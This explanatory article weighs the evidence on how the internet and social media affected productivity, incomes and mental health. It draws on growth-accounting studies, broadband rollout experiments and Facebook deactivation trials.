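# How large were the harms and benefits of the internet and social media?

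## What changed, and how can the size of its effects be measured?

The internet is the worldwide network through which computers exchange data. Social media are services on that network, such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, where users post material and view what others post. Both went from novelties to everyday habits in rich countries within about thirty years. People have credited them with faster economic growth and blamed them for teenage depression, angrier politics and the death of local newspapers. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have tried to measure these claimed effects but still disagree, partly over the data and partly over what would count as a large effect.

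### From the early web to ranked feeds

In 1995, when the commercial web was new, 42% of American adults said they had never heard of the internet, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Internet & Tech*. By 2000, about half of American adults were using it. The figures below come from two 2026 Pew Research Center reports, *Americans’ Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* and *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026*, and, for social media, from an older Pew Research Center fact sheet whose series stops in 2021.

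| Share of US adults with | First figure | About half | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet use | 52% (2000) | 2000 | 97% (2026) |
| Broadband at home | 1% (March 2000) | September 2007 | 78% (2026) |
| Any social media | 5% (March 2005) | 2011 | 72% (2021) |
| A smartphone | 35% (May 2011) | January 2013 | 91% (2026) |

The share of adults with broadband, a fast, always-on connection, took seven and a half years to rise from 1% to 50%. The share has hardly changed since 2021, and 16% of adults now have a smartphone but no broadband at home.

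Young adults took up social media much earlier than older people. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, expanded to other colleges, and opened to the general public in September 2006. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, the share using any social media platform rose from 7% in March 2005 to 41% in August 2006 and 60% in May 2008. In May 2008, the share was 2% among people over 65 and 21% among all adults, by Pew Research Center's count. The young are therefore the obvious group in which to look for any early effects of social media.

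Since 2016 the share of US adults on Facebook has stayed between 68% and 71% in Pew Research Center surveys, but what they see there has changed a great deal. Adoption curves miss this change almost entirely. Early feeds mostly showed friends' posts, often with the newest first. In 2009 Facebook switched to an algorithm that relied largely on the popularity of posts, as the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald reported. Twitter launched a ranked timeline in March 2016 and Instagram announced one that June, according to the technology site Motherboard. TikTok, which reached the United States in 2018, chose videos by the viewer's predicted interests, regardless of who had made them. Facebook and Instagram later adopted the same approach. By January 2025 Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends, according to *Federal Trade Commission v.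 Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), in which a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected a monopoly claim against the company that owns both apps.

DataReportal's *Digital Around the World* (2026) estimates that 6.15 billion people, or 73.9% of the world's population, were online in October 2026. It also reports 5.81 billion active social media "identities", but these are accounts, so the figure probably overstates the number of people.

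### Three things that studies often merge

Information technology is the widest category. It covers computers, software and telecommunications equipment, including computers that were never connected to a network. The internet is one part of it, and social media are one use of the internet. Economists who study productivity often measure the whole category, because national accounts record spending on computers and software but have no line for the internet. Their results are therefore a poor guide to Facebook's effects. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) cites work by Donati and colleagues which found that high-speed internet access increased mental disorders among young adults in Italy. That finding is about broadband as a whole, so the increase may have come from social media, gaming or lost sleep.

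A single measure of time online can also hide effects that point in opposite directions, because it averages them together. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) examined seven internet activities among 15-year-olds in 47 countries. Communication, news, learning and making content were associated with higher life satisfaction, while social media, gaming and browsing for fun were associated with lower life satisfaction. At very high rates of use, all seven were associated with lower life satisfaction.

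Even the term "social media" covers very different services. The college study by Braghieri and colleagues, which comes up repeatedly below, concerns Facebook as it was in 2004 to 2006. The blog post *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) objects that this service had profiles and friend lists but no content feed or general photo sharing. The objection seems right, and Braghieri and colleagues concede that they cannot assess features that arrived later. This limits what anyone can infer from the study about TikTok, but doesn't affect its estimate for 2005.

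### The counterfactual problem, and three kinds of evidence

The effect of a technology is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). Between 2008 and 2018, the number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83%. Smartphones and social media spread during those years, but there was also a deep recession, and people may have become more willing to report depression. Researchers can't observe what would have happened in the United States without Facebook, so they have to find a stand-in for it. The kinds of evidence differ mainly in how good that stand-in is.

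Correlational studies estimate the effects of heavy use by comparing heavy users with light users. The data are cheap to collect and cover whole populations, but the two groups differ in other ways. Depressed people may go online more because they are depressed. Braghieri and colleagues give the example of someone whose relationship has just ended, who may have both a low mood and more free evenings for scrolling. Results also depend on the analyst's choices. Our World in Data's *Are Facebook and other social media platforms bad for our well-being?* (2019) describes work by the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, who showed that researchers could have drawn thousands of papers from the same large surveys, with positive, negative and null results. Following the same people over time helps somewhat. Orben, Przybylski and Tobias Dienlin did this with 12,672 British teenagers and found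 that social media use predicted slightly lower life satisfaction later, and that falling life satisfaction predicted more use. Such correlations can show who is worth studying and where a link is absent, but they seldom establish what caused what.

A natural experiment can use an uneven rollout, comparing people who have access with people who don't have it yet. Facebook had few servers at first and wanted to seem exclusive, so it admitted colleges in batches and required a college email address. Braghieri and colleagues found the dates when Facebook opened at 775 US colleges, many of them from archived copies of its front page, and matched them to a health survey with more than 430,000 student responses.

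The method subtracts twice, first between surveys and then between groups of colleges. Suppose that poor mental health rises by 0.10 units between two surveys at colleges that gained Facebook in the meantime, and by 0.02 at colleges whose access did not change. The estimated effect is 0.08. This removes permanent differences between the colleges and anything that affected all students equally, such as a recession. It still assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without Facebook. This is a real worry because the colleges that got Facebook early were more selective and their students already had worse mental health. A check of the semesters before each opening found no sign that the groups were drifting apart. The simplest estimate was 0.137 standard deviations (a unit explained below). It fell to 0.085 in the paper's preferred version, which compares each college with itself,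 and to 0.077 when early and late colleges could follow separate trends. All three estimates point to worse mental health, but the size of the effect depends on the method.

Studies like this can show cause and effect in whole communities over several semesters, but only for the place and period of the rollout. Outages and bans can also show cause and effect. In the Meta case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia examined Meta's 2021 outage and India's TikTok ban to see which apps people turned to instead.

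In a randomized trial, chance decides who changes their behaviour. The two groups are then alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so later differences between them can be attributed to the change. Most trials of social media are deactivation experiments, in which researchers pay some users to switch off an account for a set time. The best known is by Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow. According to Our World in Data, they recruited 2,753 American Facebook users and randomly assigned half of them to leave the site for four weeks. Well-being improved by around a tenth of a standard deviation, but on most of the individual measures the team could not distinguish the change from zero. The effects were also far smaller than a correlation in the same sample would have implied.

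This is the strongest design for establishing a cause, but it has weaknesses. Participants know that they have quit and that someone is paying them to do it, the trials last weeks, and everyone else stays on the platform.

### What a tenth of a standard deviation means

A standard deviation (SD) measures how much people differ on some scale. When scores form a bell curve, about two-thirds of people score within one SD of the average. Researchers use the SD as a common unit because their questionnaires have different scales. In the Facebook trial, for instance, happiness rose by 0.12 points on a scale from 1 to 7.

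Effects measured in standard deviations (SD) are easier to picture with a clinical cut-off. Suppose 250 of 1,000 students score above the cut-off for depression. If scores follow a bell curve, the cut-off is 0.67 SD above the average. If every student's score then worsens by 0.1 SD, the cut-off is only 0.57 SD above the new average, and 28.3% of a bell curve lies above that point. About 283 students would now score above the cut-off, 33 more than before.

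The same shift causes a larger proportional increase in rarer conditions. If 50 students in 1,000 start above a stricter threshold, a shift of 0.1 SD raises the number to about 61, an increase of 22%, compared with 13% in the first case.

Real data don't fit a bell curve exactly. By this arithmetic, the 0.085 SD that Braghieri and colleagues found would add nearly 3 percentage points to a baseline of 25%, but they report 2 points. They based their estimate on a survey of more than 500 other students, which showed how their index maps onto the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question depression screen, rather than on an assumed curve. The worked example also assumes that everyone changes by the same amount. An average of 0.1 SD could instead mean that one student in ten got worse by a full SD and the rest did not change.

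### One person quitting, or everyone

An individual effect is the effect on one person of using or quitting a service while everyone else carries on as before. A society-wide effect is the effect of a whole community adopting the service, including the effect on people who never join. A student who quits Facebook on their own may miss party invitations, but if the whole college quits, the invitations will go out some other way.

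Deactivation experiments measure effects on individuals. The college study comes closer to measuring a society-wide effect because its survey covered students with and without accounts. This difference is one reason their results may differ.

### Four meanings of "moderate"

People who call the effects of the internet or social media moderate may have any of these claims in mind:

- The effect is small next to other known causes. Braghieri and colleagues put the harm from Facebook's arrival at about 22% of the harm that losing a job does to mental health. In the data of Helliwell and colleagues, the gap in life satisfaction between students with a weak and a strong sense of belonging at school is six times the gap between heavy and light users of social media. (That comparison is a correlation.)
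- The effect is small as a share of a historical trend. Here the yardstick is how much something changed over the years, and the question is how much of that change would have happened anyway.
- The effect is small in money. For things with a price, incomes and output give a first measure. Free services need consumer surplus, the value that users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Economists can estimate it by asking how much someone would want in return for giving the product up. The main sample in the Facebook trial consisted of people willing to leave for a month for $102, so to them a month of Facebook was worth at most that much.
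- There were no catastrophic outcomes, such as mass killing or the collapse of a state. Average effects say almost nothing about this, because a technology could leave the typical user unharmed and still contribute to a massacre.

Even within a single study, an effect can look modest by one comparison and large by another. Facebook's effect on students' mental health looks modest compared with that of job loss. But Braghieri and colleagues also calculated that Facebook's arrival raised the share of students with severe depression by 2.96 percentage points. That share rose by about 12 points between 2000 and 2019, so Facebook would account for about 24% of the increase, which most people would probably consider a lot for one website.

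The two figures are compatible because the average harm across a population depends on how many people are affected as well as how badly. Job loss is rare, whereas around 85% of students signed up for Facebook at colleges that had access. If one person in twenty loses a job in a given year, the harm averaged over everyone is about 0.02 SD, less than a quarter of the 0.085 SD for Facebook.

The 24% is much less certain than the 22%. It assumes that students' use of Facebook stayed roughly constant after 2005, that the effect of using it did not change, and that harm does not build up over time. The paper's results are evidence against the last assumption, since students with longer exposure fared worse. The 24% is too low if harm accumulates, but it may be too high if students learned to cope with the platform.

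## How much did the internet add to productivity and incomes?

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age showed up everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Labour productivity is output per hour of work, and over the long run it largely determines how fast average incomes can rise. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, calculated that US labour productivity grew by 2.7% a year from 1947 to 1973, but by only 1.5% a year from 1974 to 1994. Economists called this slow growth a productivity paradox because American businesses were spending billions of dollars on computers at the time.

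Growth then sped up in the mid-1990s, just as the commercial web arrived. Many people credited the internet, but computers, software and an ordinary economic boom could also explain the faster growth.

### How growth accounting works

Growth accounting divides economic growth into the parts due to labour, to each kind of capital and to a remainder. Solow pioneered it in 1957. Two economists at the US Federal Reserve, Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, used this version of the formula:

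g = s₁k₁ + s₂k₂ + s₃k₃ + s₄k₄ + wq + a

Here g is growth in output per hour. The four k terms are growth in computer hardware, software, communications equipment and all other capital, each per hour worked. Each s is the share of total income that the matching kind of capital earns, and w is the workers' share. The term q is growth in the quality of the workforce, meaning its mix of skills and experience. The last term, a, is growth in total factor productivity. It is what remains of g after subtracting the other terms, so it includes the effects of new inventions and better management, but also of errors in the data.

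Between 1991 and 1995, the stock of computer hardware grew by 17.5% a year, but hardware earned only 1.4% of business income. Multiplying the two gives hardware's contribution to annual output growth, about a quarter of a percentage point. Oliner and Sichel had made much the same argument in 1994. They concluded that people had expected too much and that there was no paradox, because computers were still too small a part of the capital stock to raise overall growth much.

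The weak point is the income share, because no statistical agency records how much income computers generate. Oliner and Sichel assumed that all kinds of capital earn the same net return, which they put at about 4% in 1997. A personal computer also lost about 30% of its value that year through depreciation and another 34% through falling prices, so to be worth buying it had to bring in 68% of its value in a single year. Oliner and Sichel therefore inferred that computers made firms more productive from the fact that firms bought them, rather than measuring the gain directly. If firms bought too many computers, the calculation would still assign those computers a normal return.

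### What drove the boom of the late 1990s?

Labour productivity growth rose from 1.61% a year in 1991–95 to 2.66% a year in 1996–99. Oliner and Sichel broke down the difference as follows.

| Source of the speed-up | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More IT capital per hour worked | 0.46 |
| Better production of computers and the chips inside them | 0.26 |
| Better production of other chips | 0.11 |
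| Total factor productivity in the rest of the economy | 0.32 |
| Other capital per hour worked | 0.04 |
| Labour quality | −0.13 |
| Total | 1.05 |

They attribute "about two-thirds" of the speed-up to information technology. That counts the first two rows, which make up 0.72 of the 1.05 points, or 69%. A table from the San Francisco Fed, which cites the same work, has slightly different figures. It attributes 0.45 points to the use of IT and 0.37 to its production, which together make up 79% of a total of 1.04. The difference appears to be mainly that the Fed's figure for production includes the 0.11 points from chips that went into products other than computers, such as cars and telephones.

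The production figures are based on prices. Chip prices fell so steeply that chipmakers must have become more efficient, or they would have gone out of business. Weak demand is an unlikely explanation for the lower prices because, as Oliner and Sichel point out, the average profit margin of Intel, the largest chipmaker, rose from 20% in 1990–95 to 25% in 1996–99.

Other economists got different answers from similar data. Oliner and Sichel estimated that computer hardware alone added 0.62 percentage points a year to output growth in 1996–99. Their colleague Karl Whelan got 0.82 for 1996–98 by assuming that old computers stay fully productive until firms scrap them. Michael Kiley, also at the Federal Reserve, got minus 0.27 for 1985–98 by assuming that installing new machines disrupts a firm's work so much that heavy buying lowers output at first. Oliner and Sichel replied that this would make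 training and support costs fall sharply once the heavy buying ended, whereas mature computer systems also need a lot of support. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh, whose figures the National Academies reported, estimated that computers, software and communications equipment together added 0.76 points a year in the late 1990s. Oliner and Sichel's comparable total was 1.08. Much of that gap arises because Jorgenson and Stiroh counted housing services as output and assumed that new equipment takes a year to become useful.

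The best-known sceptic was Robert Gordon of Northwestern University, who argued in 1999 that computer production explained the whole rise in trend productivity growth and that the use of computers elsewhere had added nothing. He treated much of the rest of the speed-up as the usual effect of a boom. After the government revised the national accounts, Gordon's estimate of the trend increase rose from 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, which left 0.2 points for everything besides computer production.

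Productivity growth rose further after 2000, even though the technology sector collapsed, IT investment fell back and the economy went into recession. This weakened the view that the earlier speed-up was mostly due to a boom. *Explaining a Productive Decade* (Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh, 2007) still found that IT was a key driver of the pickup in 1995–2000, but that it contributed less afterwards. The later gains came mostly from total factor productivity in industries that did not make IT.

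One explanation is that firms needed years to reorganise around their new computers. Basu and Fernald, in *Information and Communications Technology as a General Purpose Technology*, examined 40 American industries. Outside IT production, total factor productivity grew by 0.68% a year in 1987–95, 0.81% in 1995–2000 and 1.98% in 2000–04. Productivity growth tended to increase most after 2000 in the industries that had built up IT fastest before then. Among industries with similar earlier investment, those adding IT fastest in the 2000s did worse on productivity at the time, as one would expect if learning to use IT takes people away from production.

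A delay like this could also explain why a comparison published by The Economist in 2000 found essentially no correlation between an industry's IT investment and its total factor productivity growth. But Oliner and colleagues suggest that part of the later gains came from cost-cutting. The industries whose profits had fallen most by 2001 tended to have the largest productivity gains in the early 2000s.

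### How much of this was the internet?

All these figures are for information technology as a whole. They include the internet's contribution but don't show it separately, because growth accounting counts network equipment as capital and any savings from online trade as part of total factor productivity.

Oliner and Sichel made a rough estimate of the effect of online trade alone. They started with a high estimate of American online sales in 1999, $135 billion, of which $112 billion was between businesses. A study of books and CDs had found online prices 9% to 16% lower than prices in shops, so they assumed that selling online saved 10% of the resources, or about $15 billion. This was 0.2% of business output. Spread over four years, it is roughly 0.05 percentage points of growth a year, which Oliner and Sichel describe as considerably less than 0.1. The effect is small but not zero, though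 later writers have cited it as a finding of no effect. The estimate also covers only buying and selling, so it leaves out any savings a manufacturer made by using email to coordinate with its suppliers.

In *The Economy and the Internet*, Rivlin and Litan (2001), economists at the Brookings Institution think tank, drew on experts who had studied eight sectors, from trucking to health care. They agreed that online sales were still too small to matter much, and expected the gains to come from routine transactions in old industries. For example, processing a paper health insurance claim cost $10 to $15, but web-based processors might do it for a few cents.

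Their range of 0.2 to 0.4 points a year is for manufacturing and comes from one of these experts, Andrew McAfee of Harvard Business School. Cisco, a maker of network equipment, had estimated that the internet cut its costs by more than 5%. McAfee assumed that other manufacturers would stay well behind Cisco and projected savings of 1% to 2% over five years. For the economy as a whole, Rivlin and Litan thought it too soon for "even a serious guess", though they suggested that annual savings could exceed $200 billion. That was about 2% of American GDP in 2000, or about 0.4 points a year if firms achieved it over five years. *The “New Economy”*, Rivlin's commentary for a Federal Reserve conference, added up the sector estimates and tentatively suggested 0.25 to 0.5 points a year for the following five years.

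These were forecasts, and they relied on leading firms, which were likely to view their own websites favorably. A later statistical study used data on internet use at work in American industries from 1997 to 1999 and found that it added about 0.25 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The effect was 0.52 points in industries that used little other IT and less than 0.04 in industries that used a lot of it, perhaps because those industries already had private networks. The study covered only three years, at the height of a boom, and industries that took up the internet quickly may have been improving for other reasons. Still, 0.25 points is a reasonable central estimate for the late 1990s, with Oliner and Sichel's estimate as a floor for a narrower set of activities.

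If the internet adds 0.25 percentage points to productivity growth every year for ten years, output per hour ends up about 2.5% higher than it would have been (1.0025¹⁰ ≈ 1.0253). In the American economy of 2015, with a GDP of about $18 trillion, that would have been worth about $450 billion a year, or $1,400 per person. If the extra growth then stopped, the higher level of output would remain. Rivlin noted that many of the projected gains were one-time savings of this kind, which different firms would make in different years.

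### Why did productivity slow down after 2004?

The forecasts for the following decade were too optimistic. In 2007 Oliner and colleagues put the underlying trend in American labour productivity growth at 2¼% a year, with a range from 1¼% to 3¼%. By Syverson's figures, productivity grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 but by only 1.3% a year from 2005 to late 2015, just inside the bottom of that range.

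Home broadband and social media became common while productivity growth was slow, which fits poorly with the expectation that the internet would transform the economy. Work by John Fernald, which Syverson cites, shows that the slowdown began before the 2008 recession, so the recession was not the original cause. The same line of research links the slowdown to shrinking gains from making and using IT, which had driven the earlier boom.

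Without the internet, productivity growth might have slowed even more after 2004. Annual growth fell by 1.5 percentage points, six times the quarter point that the internet is estimated to have added in the late 1990s. If the internet kept adding that much, other causes of the slowdown could easily have hidden it. But the slowdown rules out a very large contribution to measured productivity, unless something equally large offset it.

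Some economists, including Erik Brynjolfsson, Joel Mokyr and Martin Feldstein, argued in different ways that the slowdown was partly a measurement error. GDP counts things at their market price, and people pay nothing for a search engine, a social network or a map on their phone. If progress had shifted from things people buy to things they get free, living standards could have kept rising without the statistics showing it. The same would happen if official price indexes understated how quickly digital products were improving.

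### Syverson's test of the missing-output claim

Syverson first calculated how much output would have to be missing from the statistics for the productivity slowdown to be an illusion. If productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate, American GDP in 2015 would have been about $2.7 trillion (15%) higher, or $8,400 per person. Statistics have always left out some of the value people get from products, so the existence of valuable free services isn't enough to explain the slowdown. The uncounted value must also have grown by about $8,400 per person since 2004.

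Syverson first compared countries. Productivity growth slowed in 29 of 30 rich countries, by an average of 1.2 points a year. If uncounted digital services explained this, the measured slowdown should have been larger where more households had broadband. Syverson found no such relationship in the 25 countries with suitable data. Countries with larger IT industries did not clearly slow down more either, and the slight pattern there was came from Ireland. The broadband figures date from 2007, before most people had smartphones, so they are an imperfect guide to how much people in each country later used free services.

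The next test used five earlier estimates of the consumer surplus from internet access, which Syverson updated to 2015. Four were based on what households pay for broadband and ranged from $17 billion to $132 billion a year. The fifth, from a method by Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow, was much larger because it also counted the value of the time people spend online. Syverson made generous assumptions, valuing all 10.8 hours of an average person's daily free time at the average after-tax wage of $21.90 an hour. Added to ordinary income, this made a "full income" of about $128,400 a person. The internet's surplus was at most 3% of that, or about $3,850 for each person with broadband at home. Subtracting the surplus that people with broadband already had in 2004 left a gain of $842 billion.

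Even the generous estimate of $842 billion covers less than a third of the missing $2.7 trillion. The original studies used data from 2012 or earlier, so the updated figures could undervalue services that improved later, and surveys of users offer a more direct measure. But the lower estimates would have to be multiplied by at least 20 to explain the whole slowdown. Still, $842 billion is nearly 5% of GDP. If that estimate is right, the internet brought a large benefit that the statistics mostly missed, but not one large enough to mean that the 1990s boom continued unmeasured.

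Syverson then looked at the industries that would have had to produce the missing output. Computer and electronics manufacturing, information (which includes telecommunications, publishing and film) and computer services made up only 7.7% of GDP in 2004. Between 2004 and 2015, the value they added grew by about $545 billion after inflation. To account for the slowdown, it would have had to grow by another $2.7 trillion, five times that growth, and output per worker would have had to rise by 363% in 11 years. In durable goods manufacturing, the fastest-improving major sector of the 1995–2004 boom, output per worker rose by 83%.

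The last test compared the country's total income with the total value of what it produced. The two should be equal, but statisticians use different data for each, so they never quite match. If companies were paying programmers to build products that they then gave away, the programmers' wages would count toward income, but the products would add little to measured output. Income exceeded output by about 0.4% of GDP a year after 2004. However, the gap had opened in 1998, during the boom, and was larger then. Workers' share of income also fell by 2.2 percentage points between 2004 and 2014, while the share going to profits and other returns to capital rose, which is the opposite of what one would expect if companies were paying programmers to build free products.

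Syverson argues that most of the slowdown is probably real, but he does not claim to have ruled out mismeasurement. His conclusion seems sound, mainly because the four tests rely on different data and would have to fail for different reasons. In a footnote, he suggests that workers may have started spending paid hours on social networks, which would make them happier but lower their measured output per hour. He calls this very speculative. To hold down growth year after year, workers would have to spend more paid time on social networks every year.

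### Who gained?

National averages leave out how the gains were distributed. Natural experiments with the rollout of broadband are better suited to this question.

Norway's government extended broadband through a public programme with limited funds, so places got access at different times for reasons that had little to do with local firms. Anders Akerman, Ingvil Gaarder and Magne Mogstad used these differences in timing to study broadband's effects on firms and their workers. Broadband made skilled workers more productive and improved their job prospects, and did the reverse for unskilled workers. This is probably because it helped people whose jobs involved analysis and problem-solving, while replacing some routine work.

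Chris Forman, Avi Goldfarb and Shane Greenstein found a similar pattern between places in the United States. They compared counties' wage growth from 1995 to 2000 with local businesses' adoption of advanced internet technology. Wages grew faster where businesses used more of it, but mostly in counties that were already rich, with large, educated populations and a lot of IT-intensive industry. Advanced internet use accounted for over half of the difference in wage growth between those counties and the rest. There was no sign in wages that the internet was helping poorer regions catch up by making distance irrelevant, as many people at the time hoped it would.

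The most optimistic results come from Africa. Around 2010, undersea cables brought fast internet to one part of the coast after another, and existing cable networks carried it inland. Hjort and Poulsen (2019), in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, compared connected and unconnected places in 12 countries before and after the cables landed. They found large increases in employment, mostly in skilled occupations but with some gains for less-educated workers, and little sign that connected places were taking jobs from their neighbours. Average incomes also rose.

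These results are now disputed. Sangnier (2023), in *A (partial) Replication Study of Hjort and Poulsen (2019)*, reran the analysis from the original materials and could reproduce most of it, which checks the calculations but not the choices behind them. Roodman (2024), in a comment also titled *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, changed some of those choices and found that the results largely did not hold up.

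Roodman raised three problems. Using a different method to place survey respondents on the map changed the employment results. The study also used satellite images of night-time light as a sign of economic activity, but the satellite changed at the end of 2009, just as the cables were arriving. And the strip of land that counted as connected was narrower than the location data could resolve, with no clear technical reason for its width. If many respondents were put in the wrong group, the comparison between connected and unconnected places is much less reliable than it seems. Until someone answers these points, it would be unwise to rely heavily on the African jobs figures.

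The most recent of these studies, *Crowdsourced data indicates broadband has a positive impact on local business creation* (2023), examined small areas of England between 2011 and 2015, when the average connection speed rose from 6.3 to 21.1 megabits per second. Each 1% increase in speed was associated with an increase of 0.0574 percentage points in the annual growth rate of the number of local businesses. The study used a statistical method designed to rule out the possibility that busy areas simply attracted faster broadband.

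The direction of the estimated effect is plausible, but its size is doubtful. The number of businesses in an average area rose from 326 to 375, or about 3.6% a year. Scaling the estimate up to the full increase in speed would imply an effect considerably larger than all the actual growth. The number of businesses is also not the same as output or income. The study suggests that some entrepreneurs chose locations with good broadband, so a firm that one town gains because of its connection may be one that another town loses. In local comparisons like this, both the gain and the loss count as evidence that broadband helps, so economists cannot simply add up the local effects to get a national figure.

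## What does social media use do to an individual's mental health?

Most researchers who study social media and mental health rely on questionnaires that ask people how many hours a day they spend on social media and how often they have felt depressed or anxious. In most of these surveys, heavy users report worse mental health than light users. Researchers disagree about how large the gap is and how much of it social media causes.

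### "Almost nothing" and "double the risk"

A correlation coefficient, written r, measures how closely two things go together, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 or −1 (a perfect one). Squaring r gives the share of the differences between people in one thing that the other accounts for. For example, if r between time on social media and depression is 0.13, time on social media accounts for 1.7% of the differences in depression.

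In 2019 Orben and Przybylski analysed three large surveys of teenagers and concluded that the link between digital technology and well-being was too small to justify a change of policy. A much-cited review of 226 studies by Jeff Hancock and colleagues found a correlation of 0.01 between social media use and overall well-being. The best-known critics of these results are Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist whose book *The Anxious Generation* warns of the risks of social media, and his colleague Zachary Rausch. Haidt and Rausch (2026) describe their essay, *Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough to cause changes*, as the case for the prosecution. They point out that Hancock's overall measure combined depression and anxiety with enjoyment, a sense of purpose and social connection. The same review found correlations of 0.13 for depression alone and 0.18 for anxiety. Haidt also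 took part in a re-analysis of Orben and Przybylski's surveys, which found much stronger links when it looked only at girls, social media, and depression and anxiety.

Both sets of figures can be right. Someone who feels more anxious but closer to their friends might show no change on the overall measure. That measure is a fair way to judge whether heavy users' lives are worse on the whole, but it is not much use to a parent who is worried about depression. But researchers who search for the group and outcome with the strongest link will usually find one that is stronger than average, partly by chance.

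The claim of "double the risk" comes from comparing the heaviest users with the lightest. In a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, which Haidt and Rausch cite, those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to be depressed as those who spent less than an hour. About a quarter of the girls and a tenth of the boys used it for at least five hours.

A correlation that sounds tiny can correspond to a near doubling of risk. Suppose the correlation between hours of social media use and depressive symptoms is 0.13, both follow a bell curve, and 15% of teenagers are depressed. About 20% of teenagers whose use is 1.5 standard deviations above average would then be depressed, compared with 11% of those whose use is 1.5 standard deviations below. Hours of use would still account for less than 2% of the variation in symptoms.

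Later reviews have not ended the argument. A review of 62 studies of adolescents, summarised on the mental health research website The Mental Elf, found a correlation of r = 0.14 between social media use and internalising symptoms such as depression and anxiety. In *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?*, Cotton and Gleeson (2026) report that their review of 37 studies of people aged 10 to 24 found "only a very weak link". Ferguson, Kaye and colleagues reviewed 46 studies in a paper whose title begins *There Is No Evidence That Time Spent on Social Media Is Correlated*.

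Part of this disagreement is about what to control for. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson (2026), in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health*, argues that time on social media predicts basically nothing about young people's mental health after controlling for neuroticism, family and school. But neuroticism is a tendency to worry and feel low, so it overlaps with the outcome. Controlling for it removes a misleading correlation if anxious people are drawn to social media, but it removes some of the real effect if social media makes people anxious. A survey taken at one moment can't show which is happening.

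### Does heavy use come before depression, or after it?

Cohort studies follow the same people for years, so they can at least establish the order of events. They might find that heavy use predicts later depression, that depression predicts later use, or both. *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression at a Later Time?*, a post on Haidt's newsletter After Babel, notes that a two-way relationship would still be consistent with harm. A depressed teenager might turn to social media for relief and end up more depressed.

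*The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026), one of the longest studies, surveyed 1,195 children in Melbourne every year from 2012. It compared their social media use at ages 12 to 18 with their mental health a year later. High depressive symptoms were more common among those who had used social media for more than two hours a day than among those who had used it for less than an hour, by about 6 in every 100. For poor well-being, the difference was about 5 in 100. The largest gap was for girls aged 12 and 13, at about 11 in 100, though the data are compatible with anything from 3 to 19.

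*Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata, Otmar and colleagues, 2025) followed 11,876 American children and compared each child's social media use with their own usual level. This removes stable differences between children, such as temperament. When a child's use rose above their usual level, their depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later. Depressive symptoms did not predict later use.

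The psychologist Candice Odgers has argued in *Nature* that existing mental health problems lead young people to use social media more, or differently, rather than the reverse. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cites do not show this. They accept that some studies find effects in both directions, as Orben, Przybylski and Dienlin did with British teenagers. The claim that depression leads to social media use and never the reverse is hard to reconcile with the Australian and American cohorts.

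Still, social media use can come before depression without causing it. If a girl falls out with her friends, she may spend more time online straight away and become depressed months later, and yearly surveys would show social media use followed by depression.

### What happened when people left Facebook for four weeks?

Randomized trials avoid this problem. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) reports a 2018 experiment with 2,743 Americans who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day. The researchers asked each person how much money they would want to deactivate their account for the four weeks before the midterm elections. The main comparison covered the 1,661 people who named less than $102. The researchers paid 580 of them $102 to deactivate and used the other 1,081 as a control group. Checks of public profiles showed that the group paid to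 deactivate stayed off Facebook about 90% of the time. Fewer than 2% of participants missed the final survey.

| Outcome | Effect of four weeks without Facebook |
|---|---|
| Overall well-being | 0.09 SD better |
| Life satisfaction | 0.12 SD better |
| Anxiety | 0.10 SD better |
| Depression | 0.09 SD better |
| Happiness | 0.08 SD better |
| News knowledge | 0.19 SD lower |
| Political polarization | 0.16 SD lower |
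| Facebook use after the trial | 0.61 SD lower |

Leaving Facebook freed an average of 60 minutes a day. People also spent less time on other social media. They reported spending more time watching television alone, doing other solitary activities and seeing friends and family, but they did not report meeting a larger number of friends.

People who left Facebook also spent about eight fewer minutes a day following the news, a 15% drop. On a ten-question news quiz, the control group averaged 7.26, and leaving Facebook lowered the score by 0.14. Voter turnout did not detectably change. On political issues, the average Democrat and the average Republican were 1.47 standard deviations apart in the control group and 1.35 apart among those who had left. Affective polarization, the gap in how warmly people feel towards the two parties, also appeared to shrink, but the change was too small to distinguish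 from chance. Part of the fall in the overall polarization score came from a question about how often people had seen news that favoured their own side, and the evidence for a fall is weaker without that question.

After the trial, about 80% of those who had left said leaving had been good for them. A month later, they reported using the Facebook app 12 minutes, or 23%, less per day than the control group. But among iPhone users who read the figure off their phone's settings, the difference was only 8%, which could have been chance. Nine weeks after the trial, 5% still had their accounts switched off, compared with 2.5% of the control group.

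Participants still put a high price on Facebook. The median person wanted $100 to give it up for four weeks. When the sample was weighted to resemble all American users, the average was $180, which would come to $31 billion across the country. Spending four weeks off Facebook lowered the amount people wanted for another month away by up to 14%, which suggests that some had overestimated how much they would miss it. One participant felt "way less stressed" without Facebook, while another, who spent a lot of time alone, felt "very cut off from people that I like".

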